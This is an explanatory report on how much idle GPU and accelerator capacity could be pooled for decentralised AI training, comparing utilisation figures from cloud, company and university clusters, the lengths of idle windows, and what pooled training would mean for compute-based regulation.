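# How much idle AI accelerator capacity could be pooled for decentralised training, and why the usable fraction is hard to determine

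## What it means to pool idle accelerators for training

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies, universities and governments own millions of such chips, and at any moment some of them are idle. Several start-ups hope to borrow these idle chips, link them over ordinary internet connections and train large AI models on them, without building a data centre. How much training this could support depends partly on how much capacity is actually idle and partly on how much of it outsiders could use.

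### Chips, clusters and training runs

Not every chip is suitable for training. For chips that are not already on an established list, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of the largest AI machines, requires support for the low-precision number formats common in AI training, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, and very fast memory. The graphics card in a gaming PC can do the same calculations but has less memory to hold a model. Because chips differ so much in power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's computing power relative to that of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU.

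A cluster is a set of accelerators linked fast enough to all work on one job. Much of this linking is inside a single cabinet, or rack. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from the research institute Epoch AI, Nvidia's standard rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. The largest data centres hold thousands of racks.

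Accelerators do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, they process data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment for governments, describes pre-training as the first and most compute-intensive stage, in which the model learns patterns from large amounts of data. In inference, they run the trained model to produce an output from an input. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do that many, even if the model fitted in its memory.

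Developers spread training over many thousands of chips, which must stay synchronised. In the simplest scheme, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own slice of a batch of data. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the direction in which to change that parameter. The groups exchange and average their gradients, apply the average to every copy and start the next batch. Each exchange is about as large as the model, and a big run needs hundreds of thousands of them.

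*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses round numbers to illustrate how a slow connection leaves chips idle. If the chips need 4 seconds to process a batch and 60 seconds to synchronise over the public internet, they work for 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time.

Updates can take far longer to send for real models such as DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, a single update would take about eight days, and the training run made some 235,000 updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the total at 5,000 years. A good business connection would still be too slow. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send the gradient of a model with 560 million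 parameters in one second, but DeepSeek v3 is over a thousand times larger. Even Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms*, which makes the company's case for training over the internet, acknowledges when stating the objection that internet bandwidth is roughly 100 to 1,000 times lower than bandwidth inside a data centre.

All this applies to ordinary training, with an exchange after every batch. Newer methods, of which DiLoCo is the best known, let each group of chips work alone for many steps between exchanges. With one exchange per 500 steps, the chips in Kryś and colleagues' example are busy over 97% of the time. (Whether a model learns as much from 500 steps taken apart as from 500 taken together is another matter.)

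### Whose chips they are

The new methods suit several quite different projects, and people often call all of them "decentralised".

A single company can train one model across several of its own sites without borrowing chips from anyone else. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between neighbouring data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested the approach on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. Companies usually do this because a few hundred megawatts of electricity at each of many sites is easier to find than ten gigawatts at one. They connect the sites with dedicated optical fibre rather than the public internet. Epoch AI estimated that a hypothetical 4,800 km network linking 23 sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

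Independent parties can also pool chips over the internet. The clearest case is Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) reports that each participant was expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and could join or leave freely during the run. Participants exchanged heavily compressed updates through commercial online storage. On standard tests the model performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. The run is good evidence that strangers can pool chips to train a respectable model, but it is not evidence about idle chips, because contributors earned rewards through a blockchain and some may well have bought or rented servers to collect them.

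Home computers are another source of idle accelerators. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying that figure to AI, because training is a very different workload. Volunteers have also helped to train small language models, such as a 7.5-billion-parameter model that Pluralis built through a volunteer network. Commercial schemes for gaming PCs have mostly avoided training. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes two new marketplaces that plan to pay owners for running inference on smaller open models and do not attempt frontier-scale work.

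Kryś and colleagues propose calling the single-company case "distributed" training and keeping "decentralised" for training on chips that a community provides, without a central coordinator. The distinction is useful because Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both, and anyone who treats the success of private fibre between Google's buildings as evidence about volunteers will be much too optimistic. The condition that there be no central coordinator is harder to apply. By Kryś and colleagues' account, no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised, and Covenant-72B depended on a validator, a program that scored each contribution and chose which ones to use.

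For idle chips, ownership matters more than coordination, because a borrower needs the consent of whoever holds them. Decentralised training here therefore means training one model on chips that several independent parties hold and that ordinary networks connect. These parties include people with home computers, universities and cloud companies.

### The argument for a large pool

Epoch AI wrote at the end of December 2025 that a significant fraction of the world's AI computing power could be idle for long periods, and therefore available for training over the internet. A decentralised project could reach only part of that capacity. Epoch AI wrote that "determining exactly how much is complicated", and drew comparisons with other computing networks instead. A few months earlier, Kryś and colleagues had also left the amount undetermined, and called for a precise estimate of what consumer GPUs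 and small to medium-sized clusters could supply together.

Founders in the field are less cautious. insideHPC's *AI Data Center Workaround?*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, cites Alex Cheema, co-founder of the start-up EXO Labs. He said that organisations around the world each have tens or hundreds of GPUs that often go unused, for instance outside business hours, and that together these GPUs have more computing power than data centres with hundreds of thousands of them. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, goes further by presenting a network of independent contributors as a third competitor beside the United States and China, closing the gap faster than either.

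Cheema's remark is about how many chips are idle, and it takes more than that to reach Brukhman's conclusion. The full argument needs five premises:

1. A large share of the world's accelerators is idle at any given time.
2. The idle windows, meaning the unbroken periods in which a holder does not need a chip, are long enough for a borrower to get useful work done.
3. A borrower can schedule the idle chips together, in groups that can work as a unit.
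4. The holders are free to lend their chips, and will.
5. Borrowed chips train efficiently over ordinary networks.

So a pool of borrowed chips could rival the largest data centres.

Each premise is surely true of some chips. The conclusion needs enough chips of which all five are true at once. It does not need most of them, and this is the real strength of the hopeful case: the largest single site held under 2% of the world's stock in Epoch AI's count, so a pool could lose the great majority of idle chips along the way and still match it. Whether it would lose still more than that is a question of quantity, and the premises turn readily into a formula:

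> Usable capacity = total stock × idle share × share in long enough windows × share that fits a node × share that is lent × training efficiency

- Total stock is the computing power of all the accelerators in existence, in H100-equivalents.
- The idle share is the part of that stock which its holders are not using at a given moment.
- The share in long enough windows is the part of the idle capacity that stays idle for long enough to repay the trouble of starting a training job on it.
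- The share that fits a node is the part of what remains that comes in complete nodes, a node being a group of chips that computes as one unit in a decentralised run, often a server with eight GPUs.
- The share that is lent is the part of those nodes whose holders have both the right and the wish to hand them to a borrower.
- Training efficiency is the useful training that the borrowed chips deliver, divided by what the same chips would deliver in the same time inside one well-connected data centre.

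The usable fraction is usable capacity divided by total stock. Each share in the chain applies only to what remains after the previous step, so a figure for all chips cannot simply stand in for one about idle chips. For example, if idle chips are mostly scattered across half-full servers, the proportion of all chips that sit in complete eight-GPU servers is a poor guide to the fourth factor.

The factors also depend on one another. A training method that copes well with interruptions can use shorter windows. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) is an attempt at such a method, and its tests include continuous hardware failures. A method that accepts single chips as nodes raises the fourth factor and may well lower the last. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the best published value of each factor when the values come from different studies. Errors also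 compound, so overestimating each of the five factors twofold makes the answer 32 times too large.

### Who can train, and who can watch

The largest training runs belong to organisations that can pay for the largest clusters. Epoch AI estimates that building and equipping a single site, OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, costs about $32 billion. Max Ryabinin, a researcher quoted by the decentralised training company Gensyn, says most researchers cannot contribute to the development of large neural networks because the experiments would cost them too much. Cheap borrowed chips would change that somewhat, but they would probably not put a volunteer network ahead of the big companies, which can adopt any training method that proves effective and run it on far more chips, as Kryś and colleagues point out.

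Governments have a different stake in how much capacity could be pooled, because many proposals for regulating advanced AI work through computing power. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes a decentralised training protocol, gives the standard reasons: compute can be detected and measured, authorities can deny access to it, and its supply chain is concentrated. For example, the cooling equipment of a large AI data centre is visible from space. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and cloud companies can refuse customers who break the rules.

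Training on borrowed chips would weaken most of these levers, but the law behind them would still apply. The European threshold, for example, depends on the amount of computation, wherever it happens. Inspectors, however, would have no giant building to look for and perhaps no single customer to question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of 20 control mechanisms, notes that controls on cloud companies do not cover chips on an owner's own premises. It also reports doubts that a proposal to limit the speed of links between chips would stay useful in the long term, because training methods need those links less and less. Kryś and colleagues add that if no single party controls a run, it is unclear whom to order to stop it.

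The compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think such fears are overstated. They told Transformer, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across many locations, so regulators would have few owners to monitor. This argument is strong when one company splits a run between its own sites. For a pool of borrowed chips, its strength depends on who owns the idle ones. If most belong to the same dozen companies, a large pool needs those companies' consent, and regulators know whom to ask. If they belong to thousands of universities, small firms and households, monitoring the dozen companies does not help much.

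The size of a pool matters as much as who owns the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called massively decentralised training on gaming GPUs technically infeasible, but warned that governments might one day need tools beyond the control of compute. Two years later, Covenant-72B was trained in a decentralised way on data-centre GPUs. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, it took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total and a twentieth of the EU AI Act's threshold for models with systemic risk. Models above that threshold face extra obligations on top of the Act's baseline rules for all general-purpose models. A pool that could manage a little over twenty times as much computation as Covenant-72B used could train a model that exceeds the threshold, and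 would do so outside the large data centres on which most schemes for enforcing such rules rely.

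## What counts as idle, and what utilisation figures measure

The first step in estimating the usable pool is to find what share of the world's accelerators is idle, and published figures for this differ widely. One firm puts average GPU utilisation in company clusters at 5%, Alibaba allocates 93% of the chips in one of its largest clusters to jobs, and xAI reportedly achieves 11% of the maximum arithmetic throughput of half a million GPUs. These figures can all be right because they measure different things.

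In a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 chips, the scheduler, the software that shares out chips among users, has assigned 900 to jobs. At a given moment, programs are computing on 600 of those, and each program uses about half of its chip. The operator could truthfully describe this cluster as 90%, 60% or 30% utilised. An outsider could use the 100 unassigned chips and, with the operator's help, might get some of the 300 that are assigned but not in use. It could not have any of the 600 half-used chips to itself.

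Real clusters have more gradations than that. From the most clearly idle to the least, a chip may be:

1. bought, but not yet installed or powered;
2. installed and working, but unallocated, meaning that no job holds it;
3. allocated to a job that never starts;
4. allocated to a running job that has no program loaded on the chip;
5. holding a loaded program that is inactive at the moment;
6. active, but with most of its compute units unused;
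7. busy, but doing far less arithmetic than its rated maximum.

### Schedulers, counters and calculations

No single tool measures all of these. A scheduler, such as Slurm in many universities or Kubernetes in many companies, records which job holds which chip. Dividing the number of chips that jobs hold by the total number in the cluster gives the allocation ratio. This ratio is easy to compute, but it only measures assignment. The University of Chicago's *Utilization* page, which publishes such figures for one of the university's clusters, warns that Slurm's records show that a job had a GPU, but not whether the GPU was busy.

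To find out what the chip is doing, an operator has to read counters on the chip itself, and different counters can give very different figures. Nvidia's standard tool, nvidia-smi, gives the fraction of time in which any program was running on the GPU. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) point out in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* that a job using just one of the 108 compute units (called streaming multiprocessors) on an Nvidia A100 can still register as 100% utilisation. They used a finer counter from DCGM, Nvidia's monitoring software for data centres, which takes account of how many units are active. Device utilisation is best understood as this finer figure, which the stronger studies use.

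The finer counter can also overstate how much calculation is being done. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* defines a unit as active in any clock cycle in which it has at least one group of threads, so a unit can count as active while all its threads are waiting for data. Separate counters track the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in AI.

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the arithmetic that a training run needs, divided by what the chips could do in the same time at their rated maximum. It has to be calculated because no counter measures it directly. Suppose 1,000 Nvidia H20 GPUs, each rated at 148 trillion operations per second, train a 10-billion-parameter model at a million tokens per second. At six operations per parameter per token, the training needs 6 × 10^16 operations per second. The chips are rated for a total of 14.8 × 10^16, so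 the MFU is about 41%.

### Chips that no job holds

Chips in a warehouse are clearly idle, but schedulers and counters don't record them, so they appear only in inventories and sales figures. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he had chips in inventory that he could not plug in because he lacked finished buildings with power. He did not say how many, and companies have little reason to publish the number.

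Estimates of the world's stock of accelerators based on sales include these chips, but none of them can be lent. A chip without power cannot train anything, and once the owner finds power, they will presumably want the chip for the work they bought it for. Much the same is true of installed chips that are broken or in maintenance, which made up 5.4% of installed GPU-hours at Chicago.

Working chips that no job holds are the most straightforward kind of idle capacity. They are also a much better prospect for pooling, because a borrower gets the whole chip with its memory empty. Over the year to date, jobs on Chicago's cluster held 77.7% of available GPU-hours and 73.5% of all installed GPU-hours, so GPUs were available but unused by any job for about 21% of installed hours. This is a gross figure from one university's cluster, and the hours may well come in pieces too short or too scattered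 for training.

Alibaba has published a trace of a far larger cluster. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of activity on its 155,410 GPUs, which serve 81 of the company's departments in businesses such as e-commerce, advertising and logistics. The trace does not represent a frontier AI laboratory, because more than half of the workload is online inference (answering live requests) and it excludes pre-training of the largest models, which typically runs on separate clusters with the newest hardware.

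High-priority jobs held 68% of this cluster's chips on average. Alibaba lets low-priority jobs run on the rest, on condition that it can evict them at short notice. These jobs brought the share of chips allocated to 93%, so the company's own departments had already taken most of what high-priority work left free. An outsider would have to compete for the last 7%, or with Alibaba's low-priority users for the other 25%.

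Even the allocation ratio, the simplest quantity in the trace, is uncertain, because two careful analyses of this dataset, one of the best public ones on the subject, give very different figures. In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) added up the GPU-hours in the public trace's table of job executions and got 43.4% of the GPU-hours that the machines supplied. If that were the allocation ratio, more than half of the cluster would be free, about eight times as much as the 93% figure implies. The public table may be missing some jobs, and Li and colleagues include Alibaba staff with access to the company's own records, so 93% is probably the better guide to what the scheduler had assigned.

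### Chips that jobs hold but do not use

Zhang and Liao focused mainly on jobs that receive their chips and then never start. A job on Alibaba's cluster must download its software, start it and prepare it to run before it can compute anything, and the cluster records whether the job became ready. In 52.7% of 40.1 million labelled execution records, the job never became ready. In all but one of these cases, the machine had at least as many GPUs as the job had requested, so a shortage of chips was not the cause.

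The figure is a share of records, so it does not mean that half of Alibaba's allocated capacity is unused. A record may represent one GPU for a few minutes or many GPUs for weeks. About 80% of the records are offline inference, large batches of work with no user waiting, although Li and colleagues put offline inference at only about 22% of the workload. Most of the records are low-priority, most are for a single GPU, and the median duration is 25 minutes. Training jobs, which hold chips for longer, became ready 91.6% of the time. Because 89% of the records have no identifier for the workload they belong to, failed attempts at the same job may be counted separately.

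Zhang and Liao give a figure in GPUs, 43.64%, but it comes from a simulation. They queued historical jobs on simulated clusters, with the jobs requesting between 1 and 2.5 times as many GPUs as the clusters had. They admitted the jobs in order of arrival and counted the GPUs that went to jobs known to have failed, without accounting for how long each job would have kept them. So the trace contains many failed starts, but nobody has yet used it to calculate how much GPU time they waste.

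An outsider is unlikely to get to use much of this capacity, whatever the amount. The scheduler lists these chips as taken, so somebody would first have to notice the failure and release them. Zhang and Liao propose predicting which jobs will start and admitting those first, which cut the share from 43.64% to 27.15% in simulation. The recovered chips go to Alibaba's own next jobs.

For what happens once jobs are under way there is much better evidence, because it is in units of time. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, took readings every second for 31 days, from early February to early March 2026, on 756 Nvidia GPUs in an academic cluster. The GPUs ranged from A6000 workstation cards to a handful of the recent B200s. The researchers matched every reading to the job that held the GPU at the time and concentrated on jobs of at least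 two hours, which accounted for 91% of the energy that all jobs used. They then sorted every second of GPU time into one of three states:

- Deep idle, with no program loaded on the GPU and its power at the resting level, made up 24% of the time.
- Execution-idle, with a program loaded but almost nothing happening, made up 15%.
- Active execution made up the remaining 61%.

These are shares of the time on GPUs that jobs held, so any unallocated GPUs come on top.

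The 24% is of more interest to a borrower, because the GPU's memory is empty and another program could physically use it. Some jobs begin with work that does not need the GPU, such as downloading a large model, and leave it idle in the meantime. But the job holding the GPU may need it at any moment, and each job on this cluster has exclusive use of its GPUs. To lend them, the operator would have to drop that rule and evict the borrower as soon as the holder needed the GPU.

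Counting only jobs that never use their GPUs gives a much smaller number. Sheinberg and colleagues logged 7,399 jobs over ten days in autumn 2024 on a cluster of 319 A100s at Princeton, and found that such jobs accounted for 2.82% of reserved GPU time. Lei and colleagues' figure is more than eight times as large, probably mostly because they counted idle stretches inside jobs that used their GPUs at other times, though the clusters differ too. An audit that counts only completely idle jobs will miss most of the idle time.

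Execution-idle time is nearly useless to an outsider. A GPU counted as execution-idle when every compute and memory counter stayed below 5%, and data traffic below 1 gigabyte per second, for at least five seconds in a row. The median length of the 4.6 million intervals found was 9 seconds, and 90% ended within 44 seconds. The holder's program stays in the GPU's memory throughout, ready to resume. Power use also stays high, with one L40S GPU drawing around 110 watts in this state, compared with roughly 35 watts when empty.

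The share of time GPUs spend execution-idle depends partly on how long a pause must last to count. Of the time a program was loaded, 19% was execution-idle with a five-second minimum, 24% with one second and 16% with ten. The share varied more by type of work: GPUs serving live requests were execution-idle for 61% of their loaded time, because requests arrive in bursts and the model has to stay ready between them. For training and batch inference, the share was 12% to 13%.

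Lei and colleagues also replayed published request logs from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba's Qwen service on their own GPUs, this time counting every pause, however short. The inactive share ranged from 14% to 76%. Longer gaps also exist. Debo Ray, who founded the optimisation company DevZero, told TechNewsWorld of clusters where 31 copies of a service sat idle for 22 hours a day. That is a vendor's anecdote, but copies like those are the ones a holder could shut down to lend out the hardware, because they go unused for most of the day.

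### Chips that programs barely use

The most dramatic headlines are about low device utilisation. In Alibaba's cluster, the median for online inference was 6%, so half of this work kept fewer than about one in sixteen compute units active on average. The most quoted figure comes from the software company Cast AI (2026), which found that GPU utilisation averaged 5%.

Cast AI's sample is tens of thousands of clusters that run Kubernetes on machines rented from Amazon, Google and Microsoft; TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle* (2026) gives the count as 23,000. The GPU readings run up to April 2026 and were measured directly rather than by survey. Cast AI sells software that automates the running of such clusters, and the 5% figure describes utilisation before the organisations switched that automation on. Organisations that go to such a firm may well be more wasteful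 than average, and the sample excludes chips in companies' own data centres.

The 5% figure is still believable. Li and colleagues found a similar one for online inference in their own company's cluster, though theirs is a median over jobs and the 5% is an average over clusters. Some clusters are much busier, such as one of 136 Nvidia H200s that Cast AI says sustained 49% utilisation. If the 5% gives every cluster equal weight, that cluster counts no more than one with two unused GPUs, and the average would understate how busy the typical chip is.

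The 5% figure also needs careful reading, because Cast AI's report uses "utilization" in two senses. According to the documentation for Cast AI's *GPU metrics exporter*, the firm's software collects the finer DCGM counters, including the activity of compute units, tensor cores and memory. But a graph elsewhere in the report shows "utilization" rising from about 100% to between 200% and 300% after several workloads begin to share each GPU. No chip can be busy for more than 100% of the time, so the graph must show the GPUs that workloads requested divided by the GPUs physically present, which is a kind of allocation ratio. Cast AI's *GPU utilization* dashboard page distinguishes GPUs that are provisioned, allocatable, requested and used, but readers have to work out which of these an unlabelled utilisation figure describes.

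Cast AI's press release quotes its president, Laurent Gil, as saying that "95% of GPU capacity is doing nothing". This is badly misleading for a borrower, because an average utilisation of 5% doesn't show how many chips are free. It could come from 100 chips of which five are fully busy and 95 are idle, or from 100 chips that are each busy 5% of the time. A borrower could use 95 chips in the first case, but none in the second unless the holder first moved its work onto fewer chips.

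Lei and colleagues tested this kind of consolidation on a small scale. They replayed requests from Azure on eight GPUs, first spread evenly, then concentrated on four or two GPUs with the others only lightly loaded. Average device utilisation hardly changed, but the response time that 95% of requests stay within rose by 80% with four busy GPUs and by 93% with two. An operator that has promised quick responses may not accept that slowdown, even if its GPUs have low utilisation.

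Alternatively, the borrower's program can run beside the holder's on the same chip, if enough memory is free. At Alibaba, generative inference (running models that produce text, images or video) keeps only 5% of compute units active but fills 94% of GPU memory. That leaves a little under 6 of the 96 gigabytes on an H20. Training with Adam, the most common method of adjusting parameters, takes about 16 bytes per parameter in 32-bit precision, for the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages. The free memory would therefore hold at most about 360 million parameters, with no room left for intermediate results. All eight GPUs in a server would hold under 3 billion, while Covenant-72B has 72 billion.

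Some of the 94% may be reserved but not strictly needed, because serving software often claims memory in advance for future requests. The 5% figure for device utilisation is also uncertain. Li and colleagues report a median of 26% for jobs that run Alibaba's Qwen models, which are generative and among the most popular on the cluster. These jobs are only part of generative inference, but the gap is large. Neither point helps a borrower much, because reserved memory is unavailable even when it isn't needed, and higher device utilisation leaves less compute to borrow.

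Older kinds of model leave comfortable room for a second program on the same GPU. At Alibaba, the conventional neural networks behind recommendations and image recognition use about 20% of GPU memory and 6% of compute, yet account for roughly 70% of online-inference GPU-hours. Sheinberg and colleagues found similarly low use at Princeton, where device utilisation was 29% overall, memory use was 16%, and only 5% of single-GPU jobs ever reached three-quarters of the memory.

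Programs that share a GPU interfere with each other because they compete for its circuits and memory bandwidth. Li and colleagues say that current methods of sharing either divide the chip too rigidly or cannot guarantee quick responses. Alibaba supports sharing, but its departments hardly use it. If departments with the same employer and a common bill won't share a GPU with each other, they are even less likely to accept a stranger's training job. The conventional models also run mostly on older or mid-range GPUs, which are less useful for training large models. A university is probably a likelier place for this kind of lending, since Princeton's users don't have live customers to serve. But Princeton's own users would want the spare capacity first, because the median wait for a job that needed several GPUs was two days.

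### Busy chips with low MFU

A training run can occupy every one of its chips and still have a low MFU, because chips wait for data from memory and for one another, and because some operations don't suit the matrix circuits on which the rated maximum depends. A chip's rating can also be a poor guide to its speed. One non-Nvidia chip at Alibaba, which Li and colleagues call XPU-A, is rated at 203 trillion operations per second against the H20's 148 trillion. With its original software it served generative models at only 80% of the H20's speed, so relative to their ratings it was about 58% as fast. Other jobs could not have used this shortfall. Better software later brought XPU-A level with the H20, which sped up the jobs already on the chip.

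Some of the waste is idle time within the training run itself. To train a model too large for one group of chips, engineers cut it into stages and pass each batch from one stage to the next. If one stage takes longer than the others, the rest wait. Many recent models also send each token through only some of their parts, so the load on each chip keeps changing and unplanned gaps appear. *Tessera* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba that balances the stages better and fills such gaps with other tasks from the same run. On runs of 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs, the system raised throughput by 20% to 33%, and it reached an MFU of 39% on a model with a trillion parameters.

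The Information reported in 2026 that xAI had a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of around 11% on roughly 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival firm called this appallingly low, but added that most competitors found it difficult to get past 40%. The realistic shortfall is therefore the gap between 11% and about 40%, not 100%. If xAI closed that gap, it would get three to four times as much training out of the same chips, but would have no more chips to lend than before.

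This holds as long as 11% describes chips that were running training jobs, which is the usual meaning of MFU. The Information partly blames "bursty" use, in which researchers run an experiment and then leave the chips quiet while they study the results. Idle time between jobs lowers MFU only if the calculation covers the whole fleet around the clock. If it does, and every run achieved 40%, then on average only 27.5% of the chips were running and nearly three-quarters were idle. But the fleet would also average 11% if every chip was running at that level and none were idle, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many chips xAI could have spared.

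Other evidence suggests that xAI did have spare capacity. In May 2026 it leased the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 accelerators, to its rival Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware mentions reports that the site had more capacity than users of xAI's Grok needed. No utilisation figure would have revealed this. Chips found to be spare in this way may also not stay spare for long.

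### The main figures side by side

| Figure | Population | What it measures | What an outsider could borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.7% (University of Chicago) | One university cluster, year to date | Allocation ratio, leaving out downtime | Whole chips, for about 21% of installed GPU-hours before any other loss |
| 93% (Li and colleagues) | 155,410 GPUs at Alibaba, six months, without pre-training of the largest models | Allocation ratio, including low-priority jobs | Whole chips, at most 7% unless low-priority jobs give way |
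| 52.7% (Zhang and Liao) | 40.1 million execution records from the same cluster | Share of records in which the job never became ready | Unknown, because records are not GPU-hours |
| 24% (Lei and colleagues) | 756 academic GPUs, 31 days, jobs of two hours or more | Share of job-held time with no program loaded | Whole chips, if the operator allows a second job and can evict it at once |
| 15% (Lei and colleagues) | The same | Share of job-held time with a loaded but inactive program | Practically nothing, with a median gap of 9 seconds |
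| 29% (Sheinberg and colleagues) | 319 GPUs at Princeton, ten days in 2024 | Device utilisation | Parts of chips, often with memory to spare |
| 6% (Li and colleagues) | Online inference at Alibaba | Median device utilisation | Parts of chips, and hardly any where generative models fill the memory |
| 5% (Cast AI) | Tens of thousands of Kubernetes clusters on three public clouds | Average GPU utilisation before optimisation | Unknown, and possibly few whole chips unless holders consolidate their work |
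| 39% (Hu and colleagues) | A trillion-parameter training run at Alibaba | MFU | Nothing |
| 11% (The Information) | xAI, with about 500,000 GPUs | MFU, possibly across the whole fleet | Nothing from chips that are training, and an unknown number if some were idle |

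## How long idle periods last

Two fleets of chips can be idle for the same share of the time, yet one can be much more useful to a borrower. Suppose the chips in one fleet alternate all day between 30 seconds of work and 30 seconds of idleness, while those in another work from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. and are idle overnight. Both fleets are idle half the time, but a training job that takes five minutes to start could do no training on the first fleet and could train for nearly twelve hours a night on the second.

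Supercomputer logs show a milder version of this contrast. *BFTrainer* (Liu and Papka, 2021) reports an idle share of 11.1% for Summit, a GPU supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and 10.3% for Mira, an older machine without GPUs. Yet the pool of idle nodes grew about 42 times an hour on Summit and fewer than three times an hour on Mira. Mira accepted only jobs of at least 512 nodes, so its nodes became idle and were reused in large blocks, much less often.

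### What a window is worth to a training job

Before a borrowed chip can start training, the borrower has to start a machine, install software and load the model and the saved state of the run. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) say in *SkyNomad*, a study of interruptible cloud machines, that this can take five to ten minutes for a job that further trains an existing 14-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. When the holder wants its chips back, it stops the borrower's job (preemption), and the job loses any work done since it last saved its state.

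If the holder gives no warning, the time that counts is:

> Useful time = s × ⌊(L − d) / s⌋

Here L is the length of the window, d is the time the job takes to start and s is the time between saves. The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, because work in an unfinished interval is lost. A window shorter than d yields zero.

A job that takes five minutes to start and saves its progress every ten minutes would train for 55 minutes in a one-hour idle window and keep 50 minutes of work. In a ten-minute window, it would train for only five minutes, ending before its first save, and keep nothing. The shortest useful window is 15 minutes, which yields ten minutes of work. The losses hardly matter overnight, since an eight-hour window yields seven hours and 50 minutes.

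The job could save more often, but each save takes time, which the formula ignores. Advance notice of an interruption would also help. According to *SkyServe* (2024), Amazon's cloud gives two minutes' notice before it takes back an interruptible machine, and Microsoft's and Google's give 30 seconds, though none of them guarantees it. With enough notice for a final save, the one-hour window would yield 55 minutes of work and the ten-minute window five. In a DiLoCo run, the exchange between nodes works much like a save, because work that a node has not shared before it leaves never reaches the common model.

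### Pauses, nights and gaps between jobs

The shortest idle windows fall between requests to a model that is already running. When Lei and colleagues replayed their industry logs, the median gap between consecutive requests to one GPU was four to eight seconds. Pauses inside jobs on their academic cluster were a little longer, but only 1% exceeded 836 seconds (about 14 minutes). Almost none of these windows would be long enough for the example job, even if the holder's program were not still in memory.

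Demand also rises and falls over the day, and these swings are far more promising. Load on services that people use directly peaks in working hours and drops at night, according to *MOLT* (2026), which proposes a way to use the spare capacity in such services. Over a week, peak load was 1.7 times the average for a Microsoft conversation service, 3 times for a Microsoft coding service and 4.1 times in BurstGPT, a log of requests to OpenAI's models. A holder with just enough chips for the coding service's weekly peak would need only a third of them on average, and some of the rest would be idle all night.

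It could not lend all of that surplus, because demand also has short bursts on top of the daily curve. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, examined a day of Microsoft traffic in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times the day's average load. Within one five-minute stretch, though, the busiest second had over four times the average for that stretch. Operators therefore keep headroom, which is capacity deliberately left free for peaks and failures. *MOLT* mentions a platform that by default adds GPUs whenever utilisation goes above 60%. This reserve is idle around the clock, but the operator cannot promise it to a borrower for even a minute.

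*DeepShare* (2026) reports on a week at a university cluster with 219 GPUs, where average device utilisation was 19.8%. Users submitted most jobs during the day, between ten and noon and between two and six. Research groups used up their quotas in bursts, and the GPUs set aside for them then lay idle until the next busy period, while other groups' jobs queued because of their own limits. These idle periods probably last many hours, although the study does not give a distribution of their lengths.

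GPUs also sit idle when researchers work interactively, often in notebooks, where a person runs code one piece at a time while a GPU stays reserved for the whole session. *NotebookOS* (2025) found that reserved GPUs were idle over 81% of the time, and that nearly 70% of GPUs did nothing during the session they were assigned to. Some of these idle periods must be long, but the researcher can end one at any moment by running more code, and no scheduler can predict when.

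The length of gaps between jobs depends on how large the jobs are. A large job has to wait until enough nodes are free at once, and nodes that finish early stand idle unless a small job fits the gap. Liu and Papka checked Summit's idle nodes every ten seconds and found that 58% of idle periods lasted under ten minutes. Those periods held only about 10% of the idle node-time, but they still waste training time because nobody knows in advance how long a node will stay free. If ten training nodes pause for 20 seconds to admit an eleventh, they lose 200 node-seconds, and the new node may leave before it has made up for that.

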